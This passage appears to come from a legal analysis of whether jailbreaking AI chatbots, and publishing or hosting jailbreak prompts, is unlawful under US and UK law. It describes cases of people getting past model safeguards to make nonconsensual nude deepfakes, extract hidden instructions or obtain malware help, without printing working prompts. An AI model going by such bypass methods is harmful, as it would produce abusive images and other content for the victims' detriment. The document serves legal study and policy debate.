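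Breaking the developer's terms does not make jailbreaking a CFAA violation either. *Van Buren* largely ended the use of the CFAA against people who merely broke a website's rules, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI, concluding that misusing a service one may lawfully use is not a violation. However, in another footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a gate must be code or could also be a contract or policy. The Congressional Research Service illustrates the difference with an employee who plays solitaire at work. He does not violate the CFAA if his employer's policy says that computers are for business only, but he might, at least in theory, if it forbids anyone to open the "games" folder. A ban on jailbreaking is closer to the business-only rule, since it restricts how a customer uses the model without closing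 any identifiable part of it.

### "Entering" an area or obtaining what is "off limits"

Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) give the closest legal analysis in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* They agree with Kilovaty that there is a reasonable case for liability, but think it depends on what counts as an "area" of an AI system, and that *Van Buren* supports two answers.

Some passages in the opinion describe a person entering a part of the computer where he has no right to be. On that reading, the statute probably does not cover the account holder, because he never leaves the input box. Albert and colleagues compare him to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks someone inside into telling him a secret, which may be wrongful but does not involve entering the house. Other passages refer to obtaining information located in areas that are "off limits," without requiring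 the person to go there himself. If the model or its hidden instructions form a separate area, a user could violate the statute by getting information out of it through the input box. On the broadest version of this reading, even a simple content filter would put information off limits.

The narrower reading seems better when a user wants a prohibited image. Even the broader reading requires information that is located somewhere, and the image doesn't exist until the model generates it. The broader reading is more persuasive when a prompt extracts private training data or the developer's hidden instructions, because these existed before the user asked. The same was true of the similar argument under section 1201.

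Albert and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no separate areas if it is really just a powerful database. They suggest this would widen liability, but it seems more likely to narrow it, because a customer allowed to use the model would then be allowed into all of it.

They then consider section 1030(a)(5), which concerns damage. One part of it makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damage a protected computer. This offense doesn't depend on which areas of the computer the user may access, and a prompt could well count as a command. But "damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and courts generally hold that merely disclosing information doesn't qualify. A user who makes an image on his own account doesn't impair the system or its data.

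| What the account holder does | Most relevant CFAA provision | Main point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains a prohibited image or text | (a)(2)(C) | Whether he obtained information from a closed area |
| Extracts training data or hidden instructions | (a)(2)(C) | The same, but the information already existed |
| Interrupts the service for other people | (a)(5)(A) | Whether he intended the interruption |
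| Makes the system give other people false answers | (a)(5)(A) | Whether his prompt caused them and whether this is damage |

It would be hard to prove that a prompt caused false answers, because AI systems sometimes behave in ways that their developers did not expect. An interruption of the service would be simpler to prove. In one case that Albert and colleagues discuss, an appeals court found that a union could have caused damage by sending a company so many messages that its staff had trouble using their phones and email.

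A defendant might also invoke the First Amendment. Albert and colleagues think that courts may be more receptive to this defence when the "command" is an English sentence, though a judge could say that the sentence works like computer code when someone types it into a model. The defence seems stronger for a person who publishes a prompt than for one who runs it. In 2008, the Boston transit authority sued students who planned a conference talk on riding the subway free, claiming that the talk would transmit damaging information. At a hearing, the judge said that the statute probably did not cover publication to an audience, but the case settled before he could put this in a written opinion.

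### When a ban creates a gate

Courts have applied *Van Buren* inconsistently, and *The CFAA “Gates-Up-or-Down” Metaphor Is Baffling Courts* criticises a 2022 ruling in Utah. According to Berris, that court held that a person could lack authorisation after using a computer in violation of its terms and of several letters telling him to stop. In another Utah case, the court let a jury decide whether someone lacked authorisation when he guessed the addresses of unprotected web pages that he believed their owner had meant to put behind a password. A prosecutor could cite that second case against a jailbreaker, who also knows that he is getting something the owner meant to withhold.

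A California court reached the opposite conclusion, holding that access to a website open to the public without a login is not unauthorised, even if the owner uses technology to block particular users or suspicious activity. This would help people who use a chatbot that requires no account. But both the Utah and California rulings concerned access "without authorization," and someone who is logged in has some kind of authorisation.

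An account holder may lose his authorization to use the system if the developer closes his account. If he then returns under a false name or borrows a friend's login, he is using a system the developer has personally barred him from, which looks much more like unauthorized access than merely asking a forbidden question does. Suspending an account therefore also makes a later hacking claim easier.

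Developers have little reason to bring a CFAA claim before that point. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue, but a developer would usually have to meet the same $5,000 threshold as Microsoft. *Van Buren* also suggests that only technological harm counts, such as the cost of repairing a system. That reading would also exclude most of what the woman in the images has suffered. She could not use the statute to sue the developer over a weak safeguard either, because it bars claims for negligent software design.

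### The Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if he makes a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and he knows that it is. He need not obtain anything. Access includes running a program or having it produce output, so every prompt involves access. That access is unauthorised if he lacks consent to "access of the kind in question."

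The House of Lords, then the highest British court, interpreted this phrase in 1999. An American Express employee in the United States had been allowed to open certain customers' accounts but had opened others and passed on the details for use in fraud. The court held that permission to see some data does not extend to similar data elsewhere, and that the "kind" of access refers to what a person does with the data, such as reading or altering it. This could help an account holder, since he has permission to run the model and receive its output. A prosecutor would answer that the developer consented only to prompts that do not bypass its safeguards. If the terms included that limit and the account holder had read them, they would also help prove that he knew his access was unauthorised.

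Section 3 may be more dangerous for him. It covers unauthorised acts intended to impair the operation of a computer or program, even temporarily, and carries up to ten years in prison. A prosecutor could call the filter a program and the jailbreak prompt an act meant to impair it. Authorisation here depends on whether the person responsible for the computer consented to the act, not on which part of the system the user reached.

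In a 2006 case about a teenager who had sent his former employer millions of emails, the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. A developer could argue that it consents to receive prompts but not prompts written to defeat its safeguards. The user's best reply is that he impaired nothing, because the filter ran normally, failed to block his request and kept working afterwards, whereas the flood of email interfered with the employer's whole system. That is a good argument, but it protects him less securely than *Van Buren* protects an American user.

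Section 3A makes it an offence to make or supply an article intending someone to use it for an offence under sections 1, 3 or 3ZA (which covers serious damage), or to supply it believing that such use is likely. An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form," which plainly covers a prompt on a forum. It is also an offence to obtain an article in order to commit one of these offences, so a user could break the law by copying the prompt, before typing it into anything.

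Liability under section 3A depends on whether using the prompt would be computer misuse, because making an intimate image is not an offence under sections 1, 3 or 3ZA. If a court decided that account holders don't violate the Act by jailbreaking a model, section 3A would not apply to the people who write or copy the prompts, however harmful the images. If it decided that they do, a prompt author would risk liability even if he only believed that others were likely to use his text.

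The nearest American provision, the CFAA's ban on trafficking, is narrower. It covers passwords and "similar information" that let someone access a computer without authorisation, and it applies only to people who intend to defraud. A jailbreak prompt does not log anyone in, and most people who post one are not trying to defraud anybody.

### Charging people for what they made

Prosecutors can usually avoid these problems by charging a person for what he made. In May 2024, Tokyo police arrested a 25-year-old man who had used AI chatbots to create malicious software resembling ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He had reportedly got the information he needed by concealing his purpose. Prosecutors charged him with creating a computer virus, and in October 2024 a court gave him a suspended three-year prison sentence. The offence would have been the same if he had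 written the program by hand, and the prosecution did not have to prove that deceiving a chatbot was a crime.

The Shanghai case about AlienChat, a companion app, also concerned output, but the prompts played a larger part. The two defendants were the app's developers, not users who had copied a prompt from a forum. They ran the app on a language model and had written instructions that overcame its restrictions on sexual content. In September 2025, a district court convicted them of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced them to four years and 18 months in prison, respectively. They appealed, and a higher court heard the case in January 2026. A prompt can be important evidence even when using it is not the crime. Here, the instructions helped show that the defendants had caused the model to produce obscene conversations and had not merely failed to stop their customers from doing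 so.

If a user copies a jailbreak prompt to make an unlawful image, his chat history may show that the system refused him, that he looked for a way around the refusal, and that he knew what he would get. This would help a prosecutor prove that he intended to make the image, without having to argue that the jailbreak was hacking.

Albert and colleagues found little American case law on CFAA claims based on English-language prompts, and *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the statute's application to attacks on AI as a significant open question. In 2024, OpenAI accused the New York Times of having "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts that violated its terms. But it made the accusation in a motion to dismiss the newspaper's copyright claims, so it did not have to prove the elements of a hacking offence.

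The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy also makes a federal charge less likely. It limits cases about exceeding authorised access to those where code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant knowingly entered one that was closed to him. It explicitly excludes divisions created by terms of service. A case against someone who jailbroke his own chatbot account would be hard to fit within that policy. State prosecutors don't have to follow it, though, and states have their own hacking laws, including one in California that is very similar to the CFAA.

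### What X's terms add

A user can breach a contract without getting past an access barrier. X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, banned jailbreaking in terms that took effect on January 15, 2026. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes the new restrictions more vaguely, as additional prohibitions against interfering with its services. It also says users are responsible for the content they create, including prompts and outputs.

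The ban makes it much easier for X to show that a user did something wrong. X need only prove that he agreed to the terms and broke them, not that he entered a closed area or obtained information. But the usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the company's loss, and one forbidden image costs X very little to generate, so suspending the account is usually the useful remedy. X might have a larger claim if the user's images led to an investigation or a lawsuit against it, although he could reply that X's weak safeguard contributed to those costs.

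The term making users responsible for outputs has a similar limit. It may help X in a dispute with the user, but the woman in the images never agreed to it, so it can't take away her claim against either of them. It also doesn't give her a claim, since someone outside a contract generally can't enforce it if the parties didn't mean to benefit that person.

The ban is also unlikely to stop many people. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) points out that average users don't read terms of service and that a clause is unlikely to deter more sophisticated attackers. People who test AI systems for a living are more likely to read the terms and worry about them, so a ban without a research exception may discourage the users who would report flaws.

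### Protection for researchers

The CFAA has no exemption for research, and good motives are not a defence. If using a jailbreak prompt did exceed authorised access, a researcher who used one in order to warn the developer would have committed the same basic offence as someone who used it to make fake nudes. The Computer Misuse Act was also written without a specific defence for researchers.

In the United States, researchers who test jailbreaks rely mainly on the Justice Department's discretion. Its 2022 policy tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results primarily to improve security or safety. A researcher who tests a prompt using his own account and reports it privately has a good chance of meeting this definition. Someone who posts a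 working prompt on a popular forum before the developer has had time to respond has a weaker claim, particularly if he adds a note about nudity. The policy also may not cover every kind of jailbreak research, because a chatbot that gives biased or offensive answers may not have a "security" flaw in the usual sense.

As Albert and colleagues stress, this is only a departmental policy, which the government could change at any time. It also does not stop a company from suing. Twenty-three AI experts called in March 2024 for legal and technical protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and more than 350 others signed an open letter supporting them. They wanted developers to promise not to sue such researchers or suspend their accounts. A researcher who loses access can no longer check whether the developer has fixed the problem.

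Some protection of this kind now exists, but it is voluntary. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. Both the CFAA and the Computer Misuse Act depend on a lack of authorisation, so a researcher who stays within the company's permission should not be committing an unauthorised-access offence. The permission covers only that company's own systems, so a researcher testing the same prompt on chatbots from five developers needs permission from all five.

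## Britain's 2026 offences and the liability of people who publish prompts

Under the Computer Misuse Act, a prompt author is at risk only if using the prompt would itself be computer misuse. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans some of the means of making sexual images of children with AI, whether or not anyone gains unauthorised access to a computer. Two of its offences could apply to people who publish prompts, one concerning "image-generators" and the other written guidance. An American legislature would have trouble copying the guidance offence, because the First Amendment usually protects people who publish instructions, even instructions for committing crimes.

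### The image-generator offence

British law already made it a crime to create, possess or distribute images of child sexual abuse, including AI-made ones, but not to own or sell a model built to produce them. According to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders were training ordinary AI models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and selling the resulting models. One anonymous web page linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

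Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating abuse images or in "facilitating the creation" of them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service." The images include realistic pictures and some drawings and cartoons. The maximum sentence is five years. Northern Ireland has a matching offence, and Scotland has one that leaves out the drawings.

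A person charged with possessing a generator has a defence if he proves that somebody sent it to him unasked and that he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Someone charged with possessing or supplying one also has a defence if he proves that he neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. That might help the curator of a large prompt collection who had overlooked one entry, but it isn't available to the person who made the generator. The offence has no general defence of having a good reason, but specific defences protect the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and anyone who proves that he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

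### Is a prompt a generator?

A prompt on a forum is plainly "information in electronic form," so the dispute would be about what its author made it for. The Prevention of Crime Act 1953 uses almost the same words, defining an offensive weapon as an article "made or adapted for use for causing injury." Courts treat a flick knife as made for that purpose but not a kitchen knife, even though both can injure people equally well. The 1953 Act also covers an ordinary object that the person carrying it intends to use as a weapon, but the 2026 possession offence has no equivalent provision.

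If judges take the same approach, an ordinary jailbreak prompt is a general-purpose tool, like a kitchen knife, because it doesn't specify what to ask for next. A user who adds a request for abuse images has probably adapted the prompt into a generator, and an author who publishes the bypass and the request together has made and supplied one. An author who wrote a general bypass because he wanted abuse images might also be guilty of making a generator, since the ban on making can be read as referring to the maker's own purpose.

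A prompt that unlocks sexual images of every kind is harder to classify because it would make both abuse images and lawful pictures of fictional adults easier to produce. The Act does not require abuse images to be the prompt's only or main purpose, so a prosecutor would look for evidence that the author had them in mind, such as a comment beneath the post.

The government's factsheet describes a narrower target, AI models that offenders have optimised for abuse images, and says that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers." But judges start with the words of the statute, and "information in electronic form" is much broader than an AI model. The assurance to developers fits the wording better, because a company that offers a general image generator has not made it for creating abuse images, even if it has ignored a report that a certain prompt produces them. Developers may face more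 risk from another part of the Act. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a law firm's summary, describes a separate offence of creating or supplying a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content.

### The guidance offence

Possessing "any item that contains advice or guidance about abusing children sexually" has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2015, with a maximum sentence of three years. Parliament wrote the offence with so-called paedophile manuals in mind, and its definition of abuse left out "pseudo-photographs," images that look like photographs but aren't. AI-made images generally fall into that category, so the offence didn't cover a guide to making them. In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, found people on dark-web forums sharing a guide to producing such images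 with a mainstream AI model. Two months later it found a guide to building new models from existing abuse images.

Section 75, in Part 5 of the Crime and Policing Act, closes the gap by adding "or creating CSA images" (CSA means child sexual abuse). Section 76 creates an equivalent Scottish offence, also with a maximum sentence of three years.

A defendant could argue that a bare prompt is not guidance, because it instructs a machine and tells the reader nothing. That argument seems weak if the prompt asks for abuse images, since showing someone exactly what to type is practical guidance. It is stronger for a general jailbreak prompt, which is about getting past safeguards. But people rarely post prompts without comment. If the author also explains how to adapt the prompt for abuse images, the post as a whole contains guidance about making them.

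Unlike the generator offence, the guidance offence doesn't depend on why the author made the item. A police training document or a newspaper investigation could contain guidance if it were detailed enough. People who hold such documents have to rely on a defence, and the 2015 offence provides one for anyone who proves a legitimate reason for having the item.

The offence also punishes possession, not publication, but this makes little difference to an author, who will usually have a copy of what he posted. The Ministry of Justice says in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), its guidance on the Act's pornography offences, that possession generally means custody or control and can include keeping something in an online account. If the same is true of this offence, an author who wipes his laptop but leaves the post on his account may still possess it. Someone who reads the post without saving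 it probably does not possess it.

### Start dates and internet services

Neither offence took effect when the Crime and Policing Act became law on April 29, 2026. Under section 255, ministers choose when each offence starts, except that the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland choose the dates for most of their own versions. Only some of the Act's provisions began on June 29, as DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains, although *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), by the law firm Kingsley Napley, gave that date for the whole Act. Ministers have been starting the rest in stages, and in late July the official text still marked both offences as not in force. A prosecutor would have to show that the relevant start date had passed.

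An old post containing guidance could become criminal if its author leaves it up. The Ministry of Justice warned people to delete material covered by the pornography offences before they began on November 6, 2026, because possession continues for as long as someone keeps the material. It added that publication can also continue.

The generator offence exempts internet services that only carry or temporarily store what their users send. A service that hosts a user's post is also protected if it did not know the post contained a generator and removes it promptly after finding out. The Scottish guidance offence has similar protections. These rules do not require a forum to search for illegal prompts, but a forum that ignores a clear complaint could be guilty of possessing or supplying them. Its directors could also be guilty if they consented to the offence or deliberately ignored it.

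Under section 77, anyone who provides, maintains or moderates an internet service intending to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse commits an offence. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. An unpaid moderator could commit the offence, but only with that intention.

### Prompts for images of adults and other crimes

The woman in the running example is an adult, so neither of the new child abuse offences would help her. But English law makes it easier to prosecute the man who made the images. Kingsley Napley notes that a 2025 statute already criminalises creating explicit deepfakes of an adult without consent. He could be prosecuted under it even if he never published the images, whereas the American Take It Down Act would require publication.

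Section 99 of the 2026 Act adds an offence of supplying AI tools for making fake nudes. In October, the Home Office issued police guidance on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). Kingsley Napley describes the target as software designed to remove clothes from pictures of real people. A prompt that works on someone else's general image generator doesn't fit that description very well.

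The bigger risk for a prompt author in England comes from the Serious Crime Act 2007. It is an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, either intending to encourage or assist it or believing that the crime will happen and that the act will help. A person can be guilty even if nobody commits the crime. In August 2011 two men created Facebook events proposing riots in their towns. No riots followed, but each man received a four-year sentence under this Act.

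Under the provision about belief, a person who shows a prompt to three friends can say that he trusted them, but that is harder to say about a forum with more than 200,000 accounts, particularly if other members have been discussing which women they would like to see undressed. The prosecution must still prove that the author believed the offence would happen, not just that it might, and he has a defence if he proves that he acted reasonably.

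### American law on instructions

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state cannot punish someone for advocating crime unless he is trying to bring about "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Four years later, it ruled that urging people to break the law at some indefinite time is not enough. Almost no jailbreak post meets this test. In the running example, the user made the images in June, about three months after the author posted the prompt.

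But a prompt is closer to an instruction than to advocacy, and *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) suggests that instructions can get less protection. In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following advice in *Hit Man*, a manual that Paladin had sold him. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim, because the book gave detailed directions for murder rather than merely arguing for it.

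To get a ruling on the constitutional question, the publisher, Paladin, took the unusual step of accepting for the sake of argument that it had intended to help criminals and had known that some would use the book to plan murders. Few prompt authors will concede anything like that. But the court thought a jury could have inferred the same intent from the book and its marketing, so a prompt's title and the surrounding messages could also be evidence of intent. The court also warned that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that someone might misuse the information. Paladin settled before trial, and the decision binds federal courts in only five states.

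Claimants have tended to lose when there was no evidence of a criminal purpose. In 1987 another appeals court threw out a verdict against *Hustler* magazine over an article that described a dangerous sexual practice but told readers not to try it. A 14-year-old had died, apparently while imitating the practice.

In 1999, the US Congress made it a crime to teach someone to make or use an explosive, or to distribute information about doing so, with the intent that the information be used for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give the information to a particular person while knowing that the person intends such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years. Posting bomb-making instructions publicly without such intent is not an offence under this statute.

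A jailbreak prompt may not count as information about explosives, because a prompt that asks a chatbot for a bomb recipe may contain no part of the recipe. The statute covers information "pertaining to, in whole or in part," the making of a bomb, and a prosecutor could stretch that wording to include the request. The intent requirement would still exclude most prompt authors.

| Law | What the author must have intended or known | Must someone act on the text? |
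|---|---|---|
| UK image-generator offence | Probably that the text was for creating abuse images; a supplier must disprove knowledge or suspicion | No |
| UK guidance offence | Little beyond having the item; he must then prove a defence | No |
| UK Serious Crime Act 2007 | That he meant to help a crime, or believed it would happen and that he would be helping | No |
| *Brandenburg* | That he meant to cause lawless action almost at once | No, but it must be likely |
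| *Rice* | That he meant to help people commit crimes | Yes |
| US bomb-making statute | That he meant to further a violent federal crime, or knew the recipient did | No |

### A researcher, a hobbyist and a post about a named crime

Suppose a researcher finds a general jailbreak prompt, reports it to the developer, waits for a fix and then publishes it in a paper. She has no reason to fear American law on publishing instructions for crime, because she did not intend to help anyone commit one. Britain's 2026 offences shouldn't apply to her either, since the prompt is neither designed to produce abuse images nor about them. If a prosecutor accused her of assisting crime under the 2007 Act, her report to the developer would help her show that she had acted reasonably.

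Her position is much worse if she wants to test whether a model will produce abuse images. A prompt written for that test is a thing made for creating them, even if she hopes the model will refuse. She could argue that she was trying to prevent crime, which seems right, but she would have to prove it. According to the factsheet, the Act also lets ministers permit organisations to possess generators for purposes such as testing. That doesn't help an academic whose university lacks permission, and permission to possess a test prompt would not obviously cover publishing it.

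The hobbyist in the running example posted his prompt because he was proud of it. If the woman sues him in the United States, she can use *Rice* to overcome a First Amendment defence only if she shows that he meant to help people make images like these. His note about nudity is weak evidence of that, because many nude images are lawful. She would also have to prove aiding and abetting under state law, including that his prompt gave the user real help. He is more exposed in England, because a prosecutor there could rely on what he believed other members would do. A hobbyist who is merely indifferent to misuse is probably safe in the United States, but that is less certain in England.

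Another person posts a prompt with a title that offers convincing emails from a named bank to collect customers' passwords. The title is strong evidence of purpose, so an American court could treat him much like the publisher of *Hit Man*. He might say that he was joking or warning the bank, and a jury would have to decide whether to believe him. A claim like the one in *Rice* would also require that someone used the prompt and harmed the claimant. PromptTrend found that very few shared prompts work, so he could reasonably argue that his did nothing. In England the offence of intentionally assisting fraud would be complete once he posted a text capable of helping. If the title had offered abuse images instead, he could also face the generator and guidance offences, neither of which expressly requires the prompt to work.

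### How broad should an offence of publishing guidance be?

The case for punishing guidance is strongest when a person can run the AI model on his own computer, where the developer cannot force him to install a fix. Stopping the guides from spreading is then one of the few ways to intervene before somebody makes an image. Victims also gain little from a right to pursue thousands of anonymous users one at a time. And a guide to making abuse images has hardly any lawful use, so the public loses very little if it is banned.

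The factsheet reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, more than 260 times as many as in 2024. The IWF later said it had found more AI-made abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Neither figure measures how many offenders needed a written guide, and much of the government's evidence concerns specially trained models rather than prompts.

These arguments don't apply well to a general offence of publishing guidance on bypassing AI safeguards. Such an offence could cover the student who used the "DAN" prompt, the journalists who explained what he was doing, and researchers such as Shen and colleagues. Even if all of them had a good defence, the police could seize their computers before any court heard it, and a freelance journalist may prefer to drop the story.

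Britain already has a broad offence of this kind. Under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000, people who possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist can face up to 15 years in prison unless they have a reasonable excuse. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that they planned an attack. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that the offence covers only information that by its nature calls for an explanation, which excludes things like train timetables. Parliament added in 2019 that journalism and academic research can be reasonable excuses.

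Similar limits would make a general offence about jailbreak prompts less dangerous, but they would not fit it very well. People can fairly be asked to explain why they want a bomb manual because there are few innocent reasons to want one, but there are many innocent reasons to want a jailbreak prompt. The American approach to bomb-making is a better model for prompts that are not about child abuse, because the prosecution has to prove a criminal purpose. It would miss some authors who know what their readers are doing, but in England the 2007 Act's provision about belief already covers many of them.

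## Reddit, GitHub and the liability of platforms that host prompts

Prosecuting prompt authors one at a time is slow, and many are anonymous. A host can delete a prompt in minutes or close the whole forum where people trade prompts, as Reddit did in December 2025. American law allowed Reddit to close the forum but did not require it to. European law gives a host more reason to act on a complaint, but only if the post itself is illegal, which a jailbreak prompt often isn't.

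### Reddit closes its main jailbreak forum

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak disappeared on December 18, 2025. PiunikaWeb reported that members had no warning and that visitors found only a notice saying the community had violated Rule 8. That rule prohibits breaking the site or interfering with its normal use.

Within a week, WIRED magazine published an investigation that gave a more serious reason for closing the forum. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) reports that WIRED had found a thread there titled "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy," where people exchanged prompts for making Google's Gemini change the clothes in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked the others to put her in a bikini, and someone replied with a fake image. Reddit's safety team removed the request and the image after WIRED alerted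 the company, and a spokesperson said the site's rules on nonconsensual intimate media prohibited this behaviour. It is unclear whether WIRED's questions also led to the ban.

Reddit therefore had a rule that protected the woman in the sari, but it closed the forum under Rule 8, which concerns disruption to Reddit. A prompt aimed at Gemini does nothing to Reddit's servers. Some people speculated that Reddit wanted to protect its deals to supply data to AI companies. Rule 8 does little for a victim because it does not address harm to her. It also gives the moderators of other forums no guidance on which prompts they may keep. If Reddit had relied on its intimate-media rule, it would have had to distinguish the sari thread from a post about predicting basketball results. Banning the whole forum avoided this sorting, which would have been a lot of work with 229,000 members.

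The ban may not have made such images much harder to create. In limited tests, WIRED found that basic prompts in plain English could still turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. Google told WIRED that its policies forbid sexually explicit content. OpenAI said that earlier that year it had relaxed some safeguards on adult bodies in nonsexual situations, but that it still prohibited changing someone's likeness without consent and banned accounts that made explicit deepfakes.

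But the forum offered more than prompts, since a stranger there made the image for the man who posted the photograph. Such help is a better reason to close a forum than the prompts alone, although members can meet again elsewhere. PiunikaWeb found former members gathering on Discord and moving their prompts to decentralised services, which no single company can shut down.

### GitHub's rules on dangerous code

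GitHub had faced a similar problem with code for breaking into computers. In March 2021 a security researcher posted a working attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers to the site. Microsoft had released a fix about a week earlier, but criminals were already attacking tens of thousands of organisations that had not installed it. GitHub removed the code within hours. Critics asked whether GitHub, which Microsoft owns, would have acted so quickly to protect another company's product.

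GitHub proposed new rules that spring, took public comments for a month and then changed the proposal. In *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research*, GitHub's security chief, Mike Hanley, accepted that people could have read the earlier wording as hostile to "dual-use" projects, which help both attackers and defenders. The revised policy explicitly permitted them.

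GitHub's current policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, bans using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as by distributing malware. Otherwise GitHub assumes that people who post attack code mean well. It may restrict dual-use material in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually by requiring visitors to log in, and it deletes the material only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible, and authors can appeal. GitHub recommends that authors label dangerous material and give a contact address for complaints.

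This policy doesn't clearly cover jailbreak prompts. GitHub defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. A fake nude causes none of those, so the ban would not cover a prompt for making one, and the prompt's author could say he was publishing vulnerability research. De3u, the program in Microsoft's lawsuit, looks easier to remove under the policy, because Microsoft says the group used it with stolen keys to consume a service that other people had paid for.

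GitHub has a separate rule for harmful images, which it proposed in 2024 in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. The proposal suggested banning projects that promote the use of synthetic media for disinformation or nonconsensual intimate images, but warned that removing public code also removes information people need to build defences. The rule took effect after a 30-day comment period. In at least one case, GitHub asked a project's maintainers to remove links to sites that distribute such images and said it hoped they would keep the project public.

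GitHub's current rule explicitly mentions large language models and prohibits projects that "suggest in any way" using them to create sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda or explicit media of people without their consent. The list does not include disinformation or fraud. To decide whether a project breaks the rule, GitHub considers the project's settings, marketing, documentation and links, and the help its maintainers give users.

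Suppose the author in the running example had posted his prompt on GitHub. His note about nudity alone would not break this rule, because nudity can be consensual or fictional. But if a visitor had asked how to use the prompt on a photograph of a classmate and the author had helped, GitHub would have had a good reason to remove the project. It would not matter that a prompt is text and not software. GitHub's rule on extremism expressly includes guides and instructions.

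These policies are better than Reddit's use of Rule 8 because they connect removal to a harm and often make clear what an author could change. PiunikaWeb reported that GitHub was removing jailbreak projects too, but it gave no examples. Neither policy would justify removing every jailbreak project.

### Section 230 and a prompt that someone else wrote

If the woman in the running example sued the forum for leaving the prompt up, the forum's lawyers would first invoke Section 230, under which no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that another person provided. The forum plainly provides an online service, so the parties would argue over who provided the prompt and whether her claim treats the forum as the prompt's publisher.

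Because someone else wrote the prompt, the forum would lose its protection only if it had helped to create or develop it. Courts generally require a contribution to what makes the material unlawful, so supplying a text box and a voting button does not count. The forum would probably have contributed enough if an employee had rewritten the prompt to work better on photographs of real people. Its defence would also be weaker if its own AI tool had written the prompt.

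Ranking is more controversial. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it. The court considered the recommendation TikTok's own expression. Other courts have disagreed. A list that members order by voting differs from a personal recommendation, but a site that recommended jailbreak prompts to people who had never looked for any would be more like TikTok.

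The woman's claim almost certainly treats the forum as a publisher, since deciding whether to withdraw a post is part of publishing. A complaint does not change this. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), someone had posted advertisements for T-shirts mocking the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of a man who had nothing to do with them. He complained to AOL repeatedly as he kept receiving threatening calls. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts, because otherwise services would delete anything that anyone complained about. On that reasoning, Section 230 would protect the forum even if it believed the woman's letter and left the prompt up.

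A platform that promises to remove a post may be liable if it doesn't. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude photographs. She said a Yahoo employee promised to have them removed, but nothing happened for about two months. The appeals court in San Francisco rejected her negligence claim but allowed one based on the promise, because a promise can bind anyone, whether or not they are a publisher.

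The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, made Section 230 less useful to hosts in August 2026 by ruling that it gives them a defence to liability but not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon strongly criticise the decision in *section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, because they think the statute's main benefit is to end bad cases early. A forum can still ask the trial judge to dismiss the case at the start, but if the judge refuses, it will probably have to go through the expensive exchange of evidence before it can appeal. Reddit can afford that, but a volunteer who runs a small prompt collection may settle or close the site instead.

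Section 230 also protects "users," who may include people who repost prompts. The California Supreme Court held in 2006 that a woman who had reposted someone else's article was a user and not liable for its contents. By the same logic, a person who copies a jailbreak prompt to a new forum without changing it may be safer from a civil claim than the person who wrote it. Someone who improves the prompt before reposting it would have a weaker claim to protection, because they wrote part of it.

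The members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak also had little legal recourse against the ban. A separate part of Section 230 protects services that remove material they consider objectionable in good faith, and the First Amendment restricts the government, not Reddit.

### The exceptions for crime and intellectual property

Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law. Prosecutors can charge a host with helping to commit a federal crime if they can prove the necessary knowledge or intent. They charged people who ran Backpage this way, a classified-advertising site whose staff had edited advertisements to disguise prostitution. A forum that merely tolerates jailbreak prompts is in a very different position. The exception for federal criminal law would not help the woman, because most courts do not let private claimants use it. State criminal law remains subject to Section 230.

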